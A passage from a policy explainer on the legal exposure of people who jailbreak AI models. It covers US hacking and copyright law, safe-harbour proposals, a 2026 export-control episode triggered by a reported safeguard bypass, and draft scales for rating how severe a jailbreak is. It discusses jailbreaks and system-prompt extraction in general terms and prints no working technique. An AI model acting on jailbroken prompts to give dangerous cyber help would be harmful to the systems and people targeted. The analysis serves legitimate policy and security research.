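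A jailbreak that gets weapons advice out of a model fits this definition fairly well. A test of whether a chatbot gives worse housing advice to Black users may not, since bias isn't normally a security flaw. In April 2024, HackerOne's *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* (2024) asked the department to close the gap by protecting tests for bias, toxic content and other non-security harms. (HackerOne runs bug bounties for other companies, so wider testing would probably be good for its business.)

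The Justice Department had borrowed its definition from the copyright exemption. NTIA suggested a simpler solution for that exemption, which was to treat biased or harmful output as a security flaw in itself. The U.S. Copyright Office declined, partly because nobody had formally asked to change that exemption.

Later in 2024, senior Justice Department official Nicole Argentieri said the department would update its guidance on disclosing vulnerabilities, according to Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming*. She invited researchers to raise concerns about whether criminal laws might apply to good-faith AI red-teaming. But CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that in 2026 HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, still said the department's charging policy "doesn't necessarily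 apply to all AI research". By then HackerOne had launched a voluntary safe harbour under which companies promise not to take legal action over authorised AI research.

The gap may matter less than it seems for people who test a chatbot by talking to it. A separate part of the policy rules out charging someone with exceeding their access solely because they broke the terms of a web service open to the public. That applies whatever the person was looking for, including bias or bomb recipes.

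### An example: posting a jailbreak

Suppose a researcher in the United States signs up for a chatbot, jailbreaks it into giving dangerous instructions and, without telling the company, posts the whole transcript online, including the prompt.

The jailbreak probably doesn't violate section 1201 of US copyright law, at least if the Copyright Office is right. Publishing the transcript could still infringe copyright if it includes the company's system prompt or a long passage from a book, however the researcher got the text.

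Hacking law isn't much of a threat at this stage either, because the researcher used their own account and saw only what the model sent them. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court warned against reading the law so broadly that every breach of a computer-use policy becomes a crime. A federal court had already ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that researchers would not violate the hacking law by giving job websites false information to test them for discrimination.

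The risk grows if the company sends a clear written demand to stop and the researcher opens a second account. The U.S. Copyright Office thinks opening a new account after a ban falls outside section 1201, but the Department of Justice treats someone who has received and understood such a demand as unauthorised from then on. The researcher might then need the protection for good-faith research, but they would struggle to show they had tried to avoid harm, because they published a working method for getting dangerous instructions before anyone could fix it.

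Even a researcher who clearly qualifies can't enforce the policy in court, because it is only guidance for prosecutors. It also doesn't stop a company from suing under the hacking law, as Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out. The policy wouldn't help someone who used the jailbroken model to break into another computer either, since that is ordinary hacking. Executive Order 14409 has a section on prosecuting hackers who use AI.

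The chatbot's terms of service very likely forbid bypassing safeguards, so the company could sue the researcher for breach of contract. It would usually have to prove a financial loss, which is hard when the researcher paid for the account and mainly caused embarrassment. But even a weak lawsuit can be expensive to defend against.

By far the most likely penalty is an account ban, which the company can impose without going to court. The company may also block the researcher's email address, IP address and credit card. Of the protections discussed so far, only the EU Code's promise to accepted evaluators would prevent this. Losing an account could deter academics who also use it for other work more than a remote chance of prosecution would.

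### State bills and the UK's hacking law

US states have concentrated on developers too. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills on frontier AI in seven states, four of which had become law, in California, Connecticut, Illinois and New York. None of the ten created an offence for researchers or a safe harbour for good-faith, authorised security research that uses a frontier model. Disclose.io was mainly concerned with people who use AI to test other systems and might be blocked by a cautious developer's filters, not with people who jailbreak the AI itself. In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no specific defence for good-faith researchers. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, said in December 2025 that the government was looking at one for people who find and share vulnerabilities within certain safeguards. Whether that defence would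 cover jailbreaks depends, as in the United States, on what counts as a vulnerability.

### A proposal to protect good-faith testers

The most developed plan for filling these gaps is in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre, an AI researcher at MIT, and many co-authors. They propose a standard form for reporting flaws in AI systems, so developers can see which version a flaw affects, how to reproduce it and how serious it might be. They want developers to accept reports about a broad range of flaws and to promise not to punish researchers who follow set rules. They also propose a central body to pass reports to every developer affected, which would help with jailbreaks that work on several companies' models.

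One objection is that criminals could exploit such a promise. Someone caught extracting instructions for a chemical weapon could claim to be doing research, and the prompts alone might not disprove it.

Longpre and colleagues propose protection only for researchers who follow rules on matters such as avoiding harm and protecting people's privacy. In an earlier paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre and others also suggested letting independent bodies, such as universities, vet researchers, and giving suspended researchers a way to appeal.

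This answer is convincing for lawsuits, because a company has time to examine what someone did before deciding whether to sue. It is less convincing for account bans, because a developer that sees an account collecting weapons advice may need to cut it off within minutes, before it can find out who is behind it. Vetting people in advance would solve that problem but bring back the need for an invitation, which many public jailbreakers don't have or want. Because the plan's rules come from coordinated disclosure, it probably wouldn't protect someone who posts a working jailbreak of a dangerous capability on the day a model comes out.

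## What happened when the US government acted on a jailbreak report in June 2026?

In June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model three days after its release, following a report that researchers had bypassed its safeguards. Anthropic then switched the model off for everyone. The government's action affected the developer, whereas outsiders who jailbreak models have mostly worried about what companies and prosecutors might do to them.

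### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the controls, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which set out a much less restrictive approach. It relies on voluntary cooperation between AI developers and the government, mainly on cyber security.

The order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse would coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm which ones are real and help distribute fixes. It is meant for ordinary bugs, such as those an AI model might find in a hospital's computer system. The order doesn't specify where to report a flaw in an AI model's own safeguards.

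Several agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary testing framework. The National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models the framework covers, based on classified tests of each model's hacking abilities. Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Those partners may get the model well before the public does.

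According to the order, nothing in its section on testing authorises the government to require a licence for releasing a model. But the government could still require one under another law, and the Commerce Department soon did.

Trump also told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. The order doesn't mention people who jailbreak models, so it neither targets nor protects them.

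### From release to shutdown in three days

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for using AI to defend computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both run on the same underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards to stop the public from using those abilities.

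Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, found a way past some of them. Cai and Haslett (2026) reported in Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House that Thursday. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told them that the company was responding to the administration's request for feedback.

Senior officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was among those who held tense calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Trump approved the restrictions himself, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*.

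The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all of them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

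The Amazon researchers hadn't published their method, but what happened still differed greatly from coordinated disclosure. The EU's Code of Practice allows weeks between a report and publication, whereas Anthropic lost its product roughly one day after Jassy's warning.

### How serious was the bypass?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, made the government's case in public. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported Sacks's claim that officials had told Anthropic about the jailbreak, but Amodei replied that it wasn't a serious risk and refused to fix it. Sacks said the government had imposed the controls reluctantly. According to *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026), he said they were meant to get the problem fixed and could end quickly if Anthropic cooperated.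 Kirsten Davies, a Pentagon official, also backed the decision. Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, reported that an unnamed senior official was harsher and blamed the company's "recklessness".

Anthropic called the bypass narrow. It later confirmed that Fable had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. But in Anthropic's own comparison, less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also produce the exploit demonstration, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, the bypass gave an attacker almost nothing new.

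The best outside evidence comes from Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and created the Pentagon's first bug bounty. Anthropic showed her the researchers' report. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the code under test contained some flaws that were already public and others that the researchers had planted. The models helped fix these flaws and write scripts to test the fixes, which she considered ordinary defensive work. Her description is much less alarming than press accounts of a bypass that could find unknown flaws and produce working attacks.

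Anthropic chose Moussouris as a reader, which is a reason for some caution. But she told The Atlantic that the company wasn't paying her (reproduced by the blogger Willison, 2026). She also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, so she had something to lose by criticising the department.

More than 100 security experts and leaders, including people from Adobe and Nvidia, signed a letter asking the government to lift the order. ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026) reports that they called Mythos "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". They also argued that Chinese models were only months behind, so the United States was taking good tools away from its own defenders for little benefit. The letter is weaker evidence about this bypass, because Moussouris's colleagues hadn't read the report when they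 signed.

On the public evidence, Anthropic was probably right that the bypass was minor. The administration never published evidence to the contrary, and the think tank CNAS (2026) still described the severity as contested two weeks later. But officials were understandably worried, because they couldn't yet know whether a worse bypass would follow. Anthropic itself had warned that Mythos was dangerous in the wrong hands, and someone had got past some of Fable's safeguards within two days of release.

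Even so, a known jailbreak is a poor test of whether a model should stay on the market. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt new releases, and AISI has broken every system whose safeguards it tested, which supports that argument. In the same month, a scientist at NIST, part of the Commerce Department, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* A government that wants to recall models over jailbreaks therefore needs a way to tell serious jailbreaks from less serious ones.

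### Was it only about the jailbreak?

A person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that the White House imposed the controls partly because it suspected that a group linked to China had accessed Mythos. The source didn't make clear which group or how it had gained access. Anthropic replied that the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls.

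This claim comes from one anonymous source, but it would explain some odd features of the order. A ban on foreign users makes little sense as a response to a faulty safeguard, since an American criminal could use the same jailbreak. The order also covered Mythos, which had fewer safeguards to bypass. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), one of the letter's legal grounds was the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence. If China was the main concern, the case shows less about how the government will treat the next jailbreak report.

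Some observers suspected that the government acted out of a grudge, since Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon in a dispute over military uses of its models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that it was unclear why the government had acted against Anthropic alone. Sacks denied any connection to the dispute.

The legal basis was also new. Export controls normally restrict sending sensitive goods, software and technical knowledge abroad, or sharing that knowledge with foreigners in the US. Mayer Brown, a law firm, found no earlier case in which the department had treated an AI model itself as controlled technology, rather than its source code or weights (the numbers a model learns in training). The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had told companies in three advisory opinions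 that remote access to cloud software was not one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

Allied governments also lost access, although many were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own critical systems. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau's warning that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". Moussouris saw a precedent in 2013, when an international agreement to control "intrusion software" accidentally covered the work of people who report and fix vulnerabilities. She helped negotiate the exemptions that corrected this, a process that took years.

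### How Anthropic got its models back

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, along with certain trusted partners, which were US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was publicly available again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block such requests. The company reported that the classifier stopped the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. Moussouris had predicted that any fix would make the model worse for defenders, and she was at least partly right, because the new classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests. Users face this extra blocking because of a bypass that, by Anthropic's own account, had revealed nothing dangerous.

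Anthropic also said that CAISI researchers had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This would be a notable concession, because CAISI is part of the department that imposed the controls, but this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view.

The government didn't act against the researchers who found the bypass. Pliny the Liberator also publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, but accounts of the episode trace the controls to Amazon's report rather than to anything posted online. Anthropic said on 30 June that every Fable jailbreak reported by then was minor.

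The case could still affect outside testers by changing how companies treat them. A developer that can lose its main product within a day of a jailbreak report has a reason to keep testers away or play down what they find. It also has a reason to hear about jailbreaks before the White House does. Anthropic took this approach when it opened its public channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

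### How Anthropic would rate a jailbreak

Anthropic and the administration had argued about how severe the jailbreak was with no agreed way to measure severity. Outside testers have the same problem. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reported in August that companies dispute the severity of findings even from an established tester such as FAR.AI, and decide alone when to update their safeguards.

In early July, Anthropic published a draft scale for scoring cyber jailbreaks, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The idea comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic's scale scores a jailbreak on four axes.

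| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Other available tools can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it help with? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much work turns it into a real attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
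| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The total of the four scores determines one of five Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The total sets a minimum level, which a company may raise, for instance when no quick fix exists, but may not lower.

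Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it is rated CJS-0 no matter how easy, broad or well known it is. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021 and affected widely used logging software.

Suppose someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to discover Log4Shell. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw at the time, so the jailbreak would have given an attacker something valuable and would rate as more severe. A jailbreak that produces the same output today rates CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell and the attacker gains nothing.

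By that reasoning, the bypass in Amazon's report would probably rate CJS-0 or close to it. The rule is sensible, but it turns Anthropic's defence from June into a general principle, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in low ratings for jailbreaks of its own models. If the comparison includes what rival models can do once jailbroken, then as other companies catch up, a dangerous jailbreak could score zero simply because every company's safeguards are equally weak.

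### What the scale means for publishing

On the discoverability axis, a technique that is already public gets the full score, while one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential can get zero. A jailbreak posted on X can therefore be rated higher than the same one reported privately. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic's example of a CJS-4 jailbreak is a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. A harmless trick would stay at CJS-0 even if it were published.

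This is a fair measure of danger, because more people can use a public method. But Anthropic plans to use the ratings to decide how it responds to new jailbreaks. A researcher who reports a jailbreak privately could then wait longer for a fix than one who publishes it, even though coordinated disclosure is supposed to encourage private reporting. A company could avoid this by setting deadlines for private reports regardless of their discoverability score.

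The draft excludes getting Claude to reveal its system prompt, which is popular with public jailbreakers. Anthropic doesn't regard this as a cyber security risk, and it publishes those prompts itself.

Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, calls the four axes a solid start but doubts that people will trust a scale run by the companies whose models it rates. It would prefer a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that sets security standards and is developing a rival scoring system. The newsletter's author isn't neutral either, being a founding member of that project. The newsletter also points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an AI agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. US federal agencies have already had this problem with ordinary software. Their cyber security agency, CISA, recently stopped basing its deadlines for fixes on CVSS scores,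 which don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or how exposed the affected system is.

### What changed after June

When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to notify the government of "significant jailbreaks" and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so that officials can test them. It also promised to join the new clearinghouse and to give officials earlier access to its most powerful models and their safeguards. These voluntary commitments restore, for one company, some of the reporting that Biden's executive order had required. They go further in one respect by covering jailbreaks found after release. Anthropic didn't specify in its announcement how severe a jailbreak must be to count as significant. Outsiders who report a serious one to the company can probably expect the government to hear about it.

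The administration returned to its voluntary approach. In August a White House official said agencies had finished the testing framework by its deadline and were discussing next steps, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The framework covers how well a model can hack, not how well its safeguards hold, which is what Amazon's researchers had tested.

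In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the system grades jailbreaks by the capability they provide, their scope and how easy they are to deploy, which is close to Anthropic's draft. Support from several competitors makes a common standard more likely, but it doesn't resolve the objection that developers would be grading their own failures.

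Governments don't appear to have adopted either scale. A US policy proposal from the same month, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), says AI has no common hazard scale like the one for nuclear facilities and proposes that federal agencies write one within six months. That scale would rate how dangerous a model is and set the safeguards it needs. Officials would still need a separate way to judge a jailbreak that gets past those safeguards.
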